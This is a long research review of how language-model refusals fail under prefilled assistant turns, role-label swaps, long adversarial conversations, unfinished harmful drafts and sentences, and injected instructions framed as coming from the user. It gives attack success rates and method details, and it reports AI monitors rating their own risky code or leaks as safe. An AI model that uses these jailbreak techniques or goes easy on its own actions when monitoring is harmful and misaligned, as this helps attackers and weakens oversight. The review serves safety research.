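Most prefill tests compare a reply that has a harmful opening with one that has none, so it is unclear whether the opening matters because of its position or just because it adds encouraging text. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) separated these two explanations in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, a study from Huawei. For each harmful request, they wrote a short passage in which the assistant seems to be getting ready to comply. They placed it either at the end of the user's message, just before the assistant header, or at the start of the reply, just after the header. The wording was identical, so only its position relative to the header changed.

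The experiments covered 32 open models from thirteen families, with between 3 billion and 235 billion parameters, and used five sets of harmful requests. A separate safety model classified each reply nine times, and the majority verdict counted. When the models answered directly, the passage raised the average attack success rate by 5 percentage points if it came before the header that starts the model's reply, and by 41 points if it came after. The most extreme case was ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which went from 0.6% to 96.5% with the passage in its reply. Larger models were no safer in general, and in most families they were more vulnerable.

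Many of these models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. When Li and colleagues put the passage at the start of that reasoning, the average increase was somewhat smaller, at 35 points. On AdvBench, gpt-oss-120b produced no harmful replies with the passage in its reasoning, but it produced them 35.2% of the time when the passage was at the start of its answer and the reasoning was skipped.

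Across nine models on one of the other test sets, 26% of the reasoning was harmful but only 17% of the final answers were, so some models moved from harmful reasoning to a harmless answer. Li and colleagues attribute this to self-reflection. In one of their examples, gpt-oss-20b checks the request against its safety policy and then refuses. But the final answer is also a fresh start, often with its own marker, so the model may have another chance to open with a refusal. The judge also tended to flag reasoning that merely discussed harm, which would exaggerate the gap.

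The researchers offer an explanation based on attention, the operation by which a model combines information from earlier tokens. In simplified form, the output of an attention step is a weighted sum,

$$o = \alpha_U V_U + \alpha_H V_H + \alpha_P V_P$$

where $U$ is the user's request, $H$ the header and $P$ the passage. Each $V$ is the information those tokens carry, and the weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. Li and colleagues assume that nearly all the weight goes to the most recent tokens. If the passage comes last, the output is then close to $V_P$, which is harmful. If the header comes last, the output is close to $V_H$, which they take to be less harmful.

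The paper presents this as a proof, but the conclusion depends mostly on the assumptions. After the first layer of a model, the header's tokens also carry information gathered from the request before them, so $V_H$ need not be harmless. If $V_H$ were harmless and the model used almost nothing else, the model would have trouble identifying what to refuse. Still, the general idea that recent text has more influence is plausible, and it is a version of continuation pressure.

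### Commercial models

Li and colleagues also tried supplied openings on commercial models. The table gives their attack success rates on AdvBench.

| Model | Ordinary request | With a supplied opening |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8% | 83.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.7% | 59.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.7% | 1.2% |
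| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The low figures for the GPT and Grok models are hard to interpret. A service can accept a message labeled as the assistant's without letting the model continue it. It may instead close that turn and open a new one, so the model starts a fresh reply and the test is no longer a prefill test. Li and colleagues don't establish whether this happened. Grok's service also blocked some requests with an error before any reply appeared.

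Claude Sonnet 4.5 did support prefills, so its 3.5% is more informative. That is very different from the result for Claude Sonnet 4, which refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens. The newer model may have been better at recovering, but its test was also easier, because Li and colleagues supplied a short statement of intent and Zhang and colleagues supplied a substantial piece of a harmful answer. The measures also differed, since Li and colleagues counted harmful replies while Zhang and colleagues counted missing refusals. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

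DeepSeek V3.2 is available through a chat service and through a text-completion interface, which continues a piece of text instead of answering a message. For the same harmful requests with no added passage, the attack success rate was 40.6% through the text-completion interface and 1.7% through the chat service. This suggests that refusal depends heavily on the chat format, though the two interfaces may differ in other ways.

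Anthropic once recommended prefilling to developers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. Claude 4.6 and later models do not support it, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), and cormierjohn posted the resulting error from Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. Li and colleagues list DeepSeek, Google's Gemini, Alibaba and Mistral among the services that accepted prefilling when they wrote.

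### What a prefill changes

A prefill changes the speaker, the position and the most recent text together. Li and colleagues' comparison keeps the words the same, but moving them across the header still changes all three. No result of this kind can establish the speaker hypothesis by itself, though the results fit some explanations better than others.

The content hypothesis fits the evidence worst. Models refuse less as the harmful opening gets longer. If harmful meaning triggered refusal wherever it appeared, a longer opening would give the model more reason to refuse, so refusal would stay high or rise. A weaker version of the hypothesis is that the model recognizes the harm but can't act on it in the middle of a reply. There is some support for this, since Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the assistant header partway through the reply brings many refusals back.

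The speaker hypothesis needs an extra assumption to explain why models carry on with harmful text placed at the start of their own reply. That text carries the model's own label, which seems to fit the hypothesis, but the user's request is also harmful and still carries the user's label. A model that refused whenever it saw harmful text from a user should therefore refuse here as well. One possible extra assumption is Duan and Qian's proposal that the assistant label works as a sign that the text is safe.

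Qi and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B-Chat challenge that assumption. When they prefilled the model's reply with the opening of a refusal, none of its replies were harmful. When they prefilled it with enough of a harmful answer, more than half were. Both openings carried the assistant's label and stood in the same place, so the difference must come from what they said. The label may still have some effect, but a prefill test can't show how much.

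A model can also carry on with a harmful opening it wrote itself, so the failure doesn't depend on someone else's text being presented as the model's own. Chat models pick each token partly at random, so they occasionally start to comply with a request they would usually refuse. *ShallowDefend* tested a version of this with a Llama model that was instructed to write "refuse" or "comply" before each reply but had no extra safety training. Across 1,248 samples drawn under different randomness settings, the reply was harmful about two-thirds of the time in the few cases where the model wrote "comply", and almost never when it wrote "refuse".

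The position hypothesis, that safety tuning acts mainly at the start of a reply, fits the sudden drop in the first 25 tokens well, because a model that starts after that point misses most of the tuning's effect. It fits Claude Sonnet 4's results less well. If the tuning acted only at the start, Claude Sonnet 4 should have failed about as badly at 25 tokens as at 100.

Xue and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a model can no longer refuse once its reply has begun. They put examples in the prompt in which the assistant begins to comply, stops with a word like "however", and refuses. When the first six tokens of the reply were supplied to Vicuna-13B, these examples reduced attack success from 90.4% to 6.9%. Examples of ordinary refusals, which come at the start of a reply, left it at 91.0%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so it could already refuse midway through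 a reply but seldom did so without examples to follow.

The same examples also made most of the models refuse more harmless requests. These models may have been copying the pattern of stopping and refusing, largely regardless of whether the request was harmful. That would be another case of continuation pressure, with the examples as the text being continued. Mistral-7B copied the pattern much less, and the attack success rate against it fell only from 92.5% to 83.7%.

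Continuation pressure alone can account for most of the prefill results. It explains why untuned models stay safe after a refusal opening, why chat models continue a harmful one, and why they are less likely to stop when the harmful opening is longer. But it can also be made to fit many different results, since almost any reply continues something in the text before it. A fair test needs a case where the model might not do what continuation pressure predicts.

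### A refusal followed by harmful text

*ShallowDefend* ran a depth test on replies that already contained a decision to refuse. The test used the final turns of 104 adversarial conversations and two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each with and without the paper's extra training to decide whether to refuse before replying. The researchers set the decision to "refuse", added the first $k$ tokens of a real harmful reply, and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the result was safe.

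The forced decision made even the models without the extra training completely safe when no harmful tokens followed it. Qi and colleagues got the same effect by opening the reply with a refusal. But a handful of harmful tokens after the decision removed most of that safety, and adding more made little further difference.

The extra training helped Llama much more than Qwen. Llama stayed mostly safe when the harmful text was short, but it gradually lost its protection as the text grew. Qwen gained little protection, and with longer harmful text it did about as badly as the untrained version. The researchers don't explain the difference.

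In this test, the decision to refuse and the harmful text that contradicts it both carry the assistant's label, so the label can't explain which one the model follows. Under the position hypothesis, the decision should have more influence because it comes first. The model usually continues the harmful text anyway, as it would if models mostly continue what they have just read. The gradual decline in the trained Llama shows that training can weaken this tendency for a while.

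When the researchers forced the models to start with the opposite decision, "comply", but added no harmful text after it, the trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones. One trained version of Llama did about as well as when it made its own decision, so its training had affected the reply itself as well as the decision at the start.

### Refusals that turn harmful

Replies that opened as refusals stayed refusals in Qi and colleagues' untuned models but not in a more recent experiment, so continuation pressure is not always strong enough to determine how a reply ends. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for writing software, on 300 harmful computer security requests, each with an answer that complied. They then gave it 110 harmful requests from another test set, recorded the probability that each reply would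 open with a refusal, and checked what the full reply contained.

| Initial probability of refusing | Requests | Opened as refusals, then turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

Of the 110 replies, 83 began by refusing and then gave harmful content. A model that was nearly certain to open with a refusal still did this more than two-thirds of the time.

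This is hard for the position hypothesis to explain, because the model didn't stick to the refusal it opened with. It also limits what continuation pressure can explain. The words "I cannot" had a strong effect on a model fresh from pretraining, where most text that opens that way ends in a refusal, but a much weaker effect on a model that had just learned to answer harmful requests. The training answers complied from the beginning, so they didn't teach that model to refuse first and then comply. It seems to have kept its old opening but learned to comply in the rest of the reply, with the user's request still in context.

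The experiment shows that how strongly a reply's opening influences the rest depends on training, so a model won't necessarily continue a harmful opening. But the researchers tested only one model, which they had deliberately damaged, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary chat models often abandon their refusals.

Harmful training can also largely remove a model's refusal openings. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps, and the first few tokens of the reply changed most. Tian and colleagues' model still had its refusal openings, so a test that only searched for refusal phrases could have counted most of those 83 harmful replies as safe.

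## What changes when the same harmful text is moved to another speaker or left for the model to finish?

Prefill tests can't isolate the effect of the speaker. That would require moving a harmful passage from one role to another while keeping everything else the same, which is hard because turns also differ in their position and purpose in the conversation.

### An experiment that would isolate the speaker

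Suppose a model is about to reply to a conversation made up of a user message, an assistant reply and a second user message. The experimenter puts a fixed passage, such as part of a plan for a crime, in either the first user message or the assistant reply, and a bland sentence in the other. The second user message is the same in both versions and asks the model to do something with the passage.

Moving the passage into the assistant's turn also brings it one turn closer to the new reply. To separate the effect of position from that of speaker, the experimenter needs longer conversations in which the passage comes early half the time and late half the time for each speaker. The experimenter also has to vary whether the final request is to translate the passage, assess it or continue it, because the speaker might matter in one of these tasks but not in the others.

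Every condition also needs a harmless counterpart, with a passage of the same length and form that contains nothing dangerous. A model might be readier to work on any text under its own label, whatever the text says. If $R$ is the refusal rate, the effect of the speaker on harmful text in particular is

$$S = (R_{\text{harmful, user}} - R_{\text{harmful, assistant}}) - (R_{\text{harmless, user}} - R_{\text{harmless, assistant}})$$

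Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful passages under the user's label and 50% under its own, while for harmless passages the rates are 4% and 2%. Then $S$ is 30 − 2, or 28 percentage points. The speaker hypothesis predicts a large $S$. The content hypothesis predicts an $S$ near zero. The position hypothesis does too, because the model starts a new reply in every condition. Continuation pressure also predicts a small $S$, but it predicts fewer refusals when the model has to continue an unfinished passage, whichever label the passage carries.

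The full experiment combines three roles (user, assistant and tool), two positions, three tasks and two kinds of passage, which gives 36 conditions. Researchers have run several parts of it, usually to answer other questions.

### Conversations with a real history

Microsoft's March 2025 security post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* reported that many leading models accepted altered conversation histories. Services that keep the history on their own servers avoid the problem.

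Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, did not alter the conversation history, so the model had written every earlier assistant turn itself. They tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing for an answer, and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labeled each reply safe or unsafe.

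The researchers counted depth in single messages, so the model's first reply is at depth 1, its sixth at depth 11 and its fifty-first at depth 101. Up to depth 11, each side wrote two alternative messages at every step, and the classifier scored every branch. The researchers repeated this with ten random seeds. For longer conversations, they sampled 2,500 single paths for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies.

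| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall in safe replies comes early. On the medical request, Llama's rate of safe replies dropped from 100% to 43% over five further replies, a relative fall of roughly 15% per reply. At that pace almost none of the fifty-first replies would have been safe, but 22% were. A model with a harmful history therefore doesn't always keep giving harmful replies. Either some conversations stay safe throughout or some models return to safe replies partway, but these averages don't show which.

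The models' own earlier concessions may have made them less likely to refuse, but Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that their design can't separate this effect from others. By the fifty-first reply, the context also contains 51 user messages, most of them aimed at the same goal. The conversation is long, the harmful subject has come up repeatedly under both labels, and the user has had many chances to find a wording that works. Any of these could reduce refusals even in a model that treated its own words like anyone else's.

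As the conversations went on, the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the latest message alone doesn't explain the decline. However, a message can look innocent and still refer back to a harmful request. The classifier may also make errors, since a long adversarial conversation could affect how it scores a reply.

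A follow-up could take one of these conversations up to the last reply, make a small change, and have the model generate that reply again. One version would replace the model's harmful turns with equally harmful ones written by another model, to test whether actual authorship matters. Another would paste the transcript into a single user message, to test whether it matters that the harmful turns are labeled as the assistant's.

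### The same action under two labels

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, came closest to a clean role swap, though they measured ratings of risk and quality instead of refusals. They studied AI monitors, models that check whether an action is safe or correct. In one version, the action appeared in a user turn at the start of a new conversation. In the other, it appeared in an assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating from 0 to 10. The actions included code changes with security flaws and emails that leaked confidential documents. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

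Models often rated an action as less risky when it was in their own turn than when it was in the user's. In one setting, a model acting as a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions planted in the files when the change was in its own turn. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 in the user's turn and 0 in its own. Shifts from low risk in the user's turn to high risk in the model's own were five to ten times less common.

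Two further tests complicate what looks like strong support for the idea that the assistant label makes text seem safe. In one, the researchers kept an insecure code change in the user's turn and varied only whether the prompt attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Telling a model that it had written the change had little effect, and its average ratings across the three versions typically stayed within half a point of each other.

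In the other test, the researchers placed one model's work in another model's assistant turn, and the leniency often disappeared. For code written by GPT-5, they measured how well ratings separated working code from broken code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ratings made in the user's turn scored 0.99. When GPT-5 rated the same code as its own earlier turn, the score fell to 0.92. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code placed in Claude's assistant turn, the score stayed at 0.99.

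The largest effects came when the model had written the text and the text also carried the model's label. This fits poorly with Duan and Qian's asymmetric safety alignment hypothesis, which attributes the effect to the label. Altered histories and prefills usually put somebody else's words under the assistant's label, and Khullar and colleagues often found no leniency in that condition.

The results for other people's text were mixed, though. Ratings did shift in 200 scripted situations that none of the models had produced, half of them involving phishing or scam emails. When essays on ethical questions were labeled as a model's own, three of the ten models gave lower average harm ratings and seven gave higher ones. Gemma 3 27B's ratings were 2.4 points harsher. The paper nonetheless describes lenient shifts as more common.

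The user-turn version also starts a new conversation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the label. The comparison also measures ratings rather than refusals, and a model could correctly rate a passage as dangerous and still continue it when asked.

### When the user and the assistant disagree

*User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models favor the user's statements over their own earlier ones. This suggests that those models don't treat the assistant label as a general sign that text can be trusted.

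The researchers wrote conversations in which the user and the assistant gave conflicting values for the same symbol, or conflicting colors for the same object, and the model then had to say which was right. Both answers were made up, so neither was correct. Half of the conversations ended with the user's version and half with the assistant's, so a habit of repeating the latest answer would favor neither speaker overall. The ideal experiment needs to balance role against position in this way.

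The score for each model was

$$B = \frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

where $N_{\text{user}}$ and $N_{\text{assistant}}$ count the answers that agreed with each side. A model that always sided with the user would score +1, and one that always sided with its own label would score −1. The researchers tested 26 commercial models and 26 open-weight ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came close to +0.8, which means that about 90% of their answers took the user's side. Open-weight models that had gone through instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into a chat model, also leaned strongly towards the user. Base models were near neutral, as were models trained to reason before answering, and the Claude 4 and GPT-5 models showed little or no bias.

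To find the source of the lean towards the user, Pan and colleagues trained two open chat models further on different kinds of data. Training on people's preferences between replies increased the lean, and training on worked examples of reasoning reduced it. The researchers also read 200 reasoning traces from two reasoning models, which mostly just looked for the latest value, no matter who had given it.

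These results count against the idea that models generally trust text under the assistant's label, but they don't rule out a narrower version. The conflicts were about neutral facts, so there was nothing to refuse. A model could accept the user's word on what a symbol equals and still treat harmful text under its own label as permitted. Models that sided with the user may also have just been following instructions, since users can normally decide what a symbol stands for. In addition, the researchers wrote the assistant's statements themselves, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that models respond differently to text they actually wrote.

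### Harmful documents in harmless tasks

The speaker hypothesis also predicts that a model will refuse harmful text that comes from the user. Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, tested a case where models often don't refuse. They used a model with no safety training to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, including hate, self-harm and graphic violence. They then paired each text with nine ordinary tasks and gave every pair to nine models, collecting 12,213 responses from each.

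The study reports how often OpenAI's moderation classifier judged a response harmful. It doesn't report refusal rates, and the responses the classifier judged harmless include both refusals and completed tasks with harmless results. The rates below are averages over the nine models.

| What the task mostly draws on | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| The supplied text | Translating 51.2%, summarizing 40.0%, polishing 31.9% |
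| The text and the model's own knowledge | Explaining 35.2%, writing a story 32.5%, extending the text 26.8% |
| The model's own knowledge | Spreading the message 14.5%, imitating the style 9.5%, writing new posts on the topic 7.1% |

Llama 3 had the lowest average across tasks, at 4.3%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest, at 44.8%. Newer models did not always do better, as GPT-5.2 averaged 35.5% and the older GPT-4 Turbo 21.7%.

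All of the harmful text was in the user's message, so a model that refused whenever harmful text appeared under the user's label would have scored near zero on every task. The speaker hypothesis could still hold if the models treated the document as a third party's work, but it would then have to explain how a model identifies who is speaking within a single message.

Some of the gap between translating and summarizing may come from differences in the output rather than in how readily the models complied. A faithful translation of a hateful text is itself hateful, so the classifier should count it as harmful whenever the model completes the task. A summary can describe the same text without repeating its worst parts.

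Chu and colleagues also varied how much of a document was harmful while keeping its length about the same. As the harmful share rose from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful translations fell by between 29 and 49 percentage points in four of the six models they tested. Using several different harmful texts instead of copies of one also lowered the rate in those four models. More harmful text in a user's document therefore seems to make refusal more likely, as the content hypothesis predicts, whereas more harmful text in the model's own reply led to fewer refusals in the prefill tests. A model that responded to content alone would not behave in both ways, but the tasks also differ, since the document test asks for a translation and the prefill test has the model continue its reply.

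In another experiment, researchers asked the models to check whether each of 94 hateful texts was safe before translating it. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations fell from 100% to 27.7%, and the other five models' rates ended up below 5%. The researchers conclude that the models can recognize harmful content but don't always use that ability unless prompted.

However, every text in that experiment was harmful, so the models may have become readier to refuse anything. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives reason to suspect this, because it found that such instructions change how readily a model refuses more than how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. The instructions it tested include some that tell a model to transform supplied text without adding harmful detail. Including harmless documents in Chu and colleagues'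 experiment would have settled which of the two effects they had found.

### Is it a mistake to translate a harmful text?

Chu and colleagues think a well-behaved model should stop translating when the text is harmful. They compare the model to a professional translator and cite an international translators' association whose code of ethics, by their account, requires members to turn down material that could harm the public interest. They also point out that a translation can make a harmful text readable to people who could not have understood the original.

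*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* instead counts such refusals as errors. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) gives practical support for this view. It studied systems that detect toxic posts in many languages by first translating them into English. When the translating model refused, the toxic post never reached the classifier. Switching from Llama 3 to a model tuned for translation reduced refusals in every language.

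The two sides have different texts in mind. A moderator who needs an abusive post in English can't do the job without a translation, and translating the post doesn't make it more harmful. Translating instructions for making a weapon, however, gives them to someone who couldn't use them before. OpenAI's reasoning that people gain little from a translation of a text they already have works for the abusive post, but it is weak for weapon instructions that the user can't read in the original. So a single rate of "harmful translations" across ten categories mixes responses that most people would want with some that most would not.

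Extending a harmful text is a better test, because the model has to add to the harm, which OpenAI's rule also forbids. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses to 35.4% of these requests. The new harm may still be limited, since harmful responses on this task averaged 4.8 on Chu and colleagues' 1-to-5 scale of how far they drew on the supplied text. The models were far less likely to write new hateful posts than to pass on what the user had given them. A sensible rule would make roughly the same distinction, although the models don't apply it reliably.

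### Drafts that the user wants finished

In a draft with gaps, the user supplies part of the text and leaves the rest for the model to write. In *HarDBench*, Kim, Han and Chang (2026) tested eight models on 400 unfinished drafts about explosives, drugs, weapons and cyberattacks. They compared replies to a direct harmful question, a draft on its own, and a draft with a request to edit and complete it. GPT-4o scored each reply for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

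Averaged over the eight models, the attack success rate was 35% for the direct questions, 28% for the drafts alone and 90% for the drafts with an editing request. For GPT-4o as the model under test, the rates were 18%, 24% and 97%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate for the direct questions (62%) than for the drafts alone (18%), but it also reached 88% for the drafts with an editing request.

The task made the difference in this jump. The speaker hypothesis can't explain it, because the user sent everything in all three conditions, and the position hypothesis can't either, because the model always started a fresh reply. Continuation pressure alone doesn't explain it, since the bare drafts were just as unfinished and models seldom completed them in a seriously harmful way.

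Part of that is unsurprising. The editing request asked for missing detail, and therefore for a more harmful result. A draft with no request gives the model no task, and a puzzled reply would count as safe. A request to correct only the spelling would be a useful control, because it would show whether models add harmful material to a draft without being asked.

Whatever the exact cause, requests for editing seem to look less dangerous than questions. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 85% of the direct questions but only 22% of the drafts with an editing request, even though the drafts were openly harmful. The classifier doesn't write replies, so the problem isn't specific to how chat models take turns.

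*DeflectBench* (2026) found a similar pattern with less dangerous material. It combined 80 claims with seven ways of asking a model for a misleading argument. Each claim's average refusal rate was between 19% and 30%, but refusal rates varied sharply with the way of asking, and one way brought them close to zero in all four models. The claims weren't chosen to range from harmless to dangerous, so the study was a weak test of whether content matters. The seven ways of asking also differed in several respects at once, including the stated purpose and the format of the answer.

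### Sentences that the model has to finish

In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, Kim, Park and Choi (2026) tested unfinished sentences without an editing request. They wrote each harmful question both in full and broken off partway, then compared the attack success rates in six open models. The rate was higher for the unfinished version in every model.

The timing of the refusals fits the sentence-completion explanation better than the position hypothesis. Models tended to finish the harmful sentence before refusing, and they refused even later when the researchers told them not to end the sentence. A refusal is a new sentence and doesn't fit grammatically in the middle of another, so the next good place for it is the end of the current sentence.

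The researchers also found individual neurons whose activity rose at the ends of sentences. Doubling that activity led to more immediate refusals, which suggests that the model's tendency to finish the sentence delays refusal. Quadrupling it mostly produced irrelevant text.

Incompleteness explains only part of the effect, because the sort of continuation an ending invites also matters. The researchers tried nine kinds of unfinished ending, and the attack success rate varied widely among them. Two kinds produced fewer harmful replies than the complete question did. Sentence completion can't explain all of the prefill results either. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusals in the 50 tokens after a harmful opening, which is usually enough for a sentence to end, and found few in several models.

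Kim, Park and Choi did not vary the speaker, and neither did *HarDBench*, where the unfinished text always came from the user. Both show that models will complete harmful text even when it isn't labeled as the assistant's, as continuation pressure predicts. They can't show whether that label would make models more likely to complete it.

Training results from both studies suggest that refusal remains tied to the form of the requests used in training. Kim, Han and Chang trained Mistral-7B to refuse direct harmful questions. The attack success rate on those questions fell from 47.5% to zero, but the rate on drafts with an editing request rose from 85% to 90%. Training on harmful drafts, mixed with harmless drafts in the same style, brought the rate on drafts to zero but left the rate on direct questions at 27%. When Kim, Park and Choi trained a Llama model to refuse after three of their nine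 kinds of ending, it improved little or got worse on most of the other kinds. They attribute this to shortcut learning, in which the model learned distinctive phrases instead of the harm the sentences had in common.

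## How does a model decide who wrote a piece of text?

The speaker hypothesis only makes sense if a model can tell speakers apart. A role swap changes the label on a passage, and testers usually assume that the model then attributes the passage to a different speaker. Ye and colleagues checked that assumption by looking inside several open models and found that how a passage is written often influences this attribution more than its label does.

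### Reading a role from a model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations hold the information the model has computed about the token so far. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations.

In real conversations, text with the user's label also tends to read like a question or a request. A role probe trained on these conversations to predict each token's role could therefore learn to detect questions and ignore the label, and nobody could tell this from its accuracy.

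Ye and colleagues avoided this by using text that belongs to no role. They took 250 passages from ordinary web pages and made five copies of each, one for each role they studied: system, user, assistant, tool, and reasoning, which has its own markers. The wording was the same in all five copies, so the probe couldn't use it to identify the role. They also added random filler where a template would otherwise have made one role's text start later than the others. They trained the probe only on activations from the passage, leaving out those from the markers.

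For a token with activations $h$, the probe gives each role $r$ a probability

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{w_s \cdot h + b_s}}$$

where training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$, and the sum runs over all the roles. A token's "user score" is the probability the probe gives to the user role, and its "reasoning score" is the probability for the reasoning role. Ye and colleagues trained a probe for every layer and mostly report the middle one. They accepted a probe only if it worked on web text it had not seen and also on real conversations, which its training never included.

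### A conversation about tomatoes

The researchers' main example is a short exchange about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b. They gave the model the same conversation with three different sets of markers and measured the reasoning score of the text it had originally written as reasoning.

| Markers on the conversation | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Correct markers | 85% |
| No markers | 83% |
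| Everything marked as the user's | 85% |

With the correct markers, the probe gave the user's messages a reasoning score of 3% and the model's answers 5%, so it could tell the roles apart. When all the text was marked as the user's, the probe gave the reasoning text a user score of only 2% and still gave the answers an assistant score of 92%.

The probe learned only from markers, yet it gave almost the same result after the markers were removed. Ye and colleagues propose that this happens because markers and writing style shift the activations in the same direction. An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A probe chooses between the user and tool roles, and its user score is $1/(1+e^{-(t+s)})$, where $t$ comes from the marker and $s$ from the style. Web text has no particular style, so $s$ is 0. If the user marker adds 2 and the tool marker subtracts 2, the probe gives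 web text a user score of 88% under the user marker and 12% under the tool marker, so it detects markers fairly well.

Now suppose a message reads as though a user wrote it, and that style adds 4. The user score is 99.8% with the user marker, 98% with no marker and 88% with the tool marker. Style decides the outcome even though the probe has learned nothing about it.

### Style and labels in four models

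Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, in which the user messages came from real people and each model wrote its own replies. They then put each whole conversation under the tool label, as if it had come from a web page.

| Model | User's text, user label | User's text, tool label | Model's text, assistant label | Model's text, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
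| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

The two columns for the user's text give the average user score, and the two for the model's text give the average assistant score. Under the tool label, the user's text kept a user score of 76% to 88%, and the models' own text kept an assistant score of 85% to 98%. All of these scores would be close to zero if labels determined them.

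The label seems to have a real effect in some models, though style usually outweighs it. Near 100%, a small change in percentage can mean a large change in odds. In gpt-oss-20b, a drop from 99.7% to 87.6% takes the odds that the text is the user's from about 330 to 1 down to 7 to 1. In Qwen, the odds only go from 5 to 1 down to 3 to 1. These odds are rough because the percentages are averages over many tokens, but they suggest that Ye and colleagues go too far when they sometimes write as if the models ignored the label.

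This makes the role swaps described earlier harder to interpret. When a tester pastes someone else's harmful passage into the assistant's turn, the passage is labeled as the model's, but the model may still not represent it as its own writing. That could be why Khullar and colleagues often found no leniency when one model's work was placed in another model's assistant turn. This explanation is a guess, because Ye and colleagues deliberately used each model's own replies and did not test other people's writing under the assistant label.

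### Position and stated sources

Position, like style, can compete with the label as a cue. Real system messages nearly always come first, so a model could learn to treat early text as the system's. Ye and colleagues tested this in gpt-oss-20b by removing the markers from 200 conversations, shuffling the turns, and inserting a correctly marked system message 100 tokens in. The marked message got a system score of about 5%, while unmarked text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Ye and colleagues think this explains why several earlier studies found that swapping system and user text often leaves a model's behavior unchanged. The result also supports a suggestion by Wang and colleagues that models use position as a stand-in for priority.

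In 160 cases where the system message and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of system score to user score helped predict which one the model would follow. Its accuracy was 0.74, compared with 0.59 for text length and 0.5 for guessing.

A model can also infer a text's role from a plain statement about where the text came from. Ye and colleagues asked an agent (a model that can run commands) to summarize a web page that contained an instruction to leak a private file. They framed the same instruction in 212 ways. Framings that attributed it to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Over 1,000 trials, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the user score was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest.

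The researchers controlled for the role that each framing claimed, since attributing an instruction to the user might make it more effective for some unrelated reason. The user score still predicted success. They estimated that a rise of 10 percentage points in the score multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8.

Labeling a text with an ordinary word can greatly change what a model does with it. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) put a short, misleading answer in the prompt and varied the word in front of it. Models adopted the answer 76.0% of the time when the word was "Reference", 52.6% when it was "Instruction", 5.2% when it was "Example" and 15.2% when there was no label. These words describe what a text is for rather than who wrote it, but the results are strong evidence that models pay attention to labels.

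Ye and colleagues use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model represents text as belonging to a different role from the one it is labeled with. This can happen without an attacker. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, describe a known problem in which Claude writes something in its own turn that sounds like a user's command, then later acts on it as though the user had given it. If an agent needs a person's permission before doing something serious, this mistake amounts to the agent approving its own request.

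### Does perceived authorship change refusal?

Ye and colleagues placed text that imitated a model's own reasoning in the user's message, along with a harmful request. This made all six OpenAI models they tested less likely to refuse.

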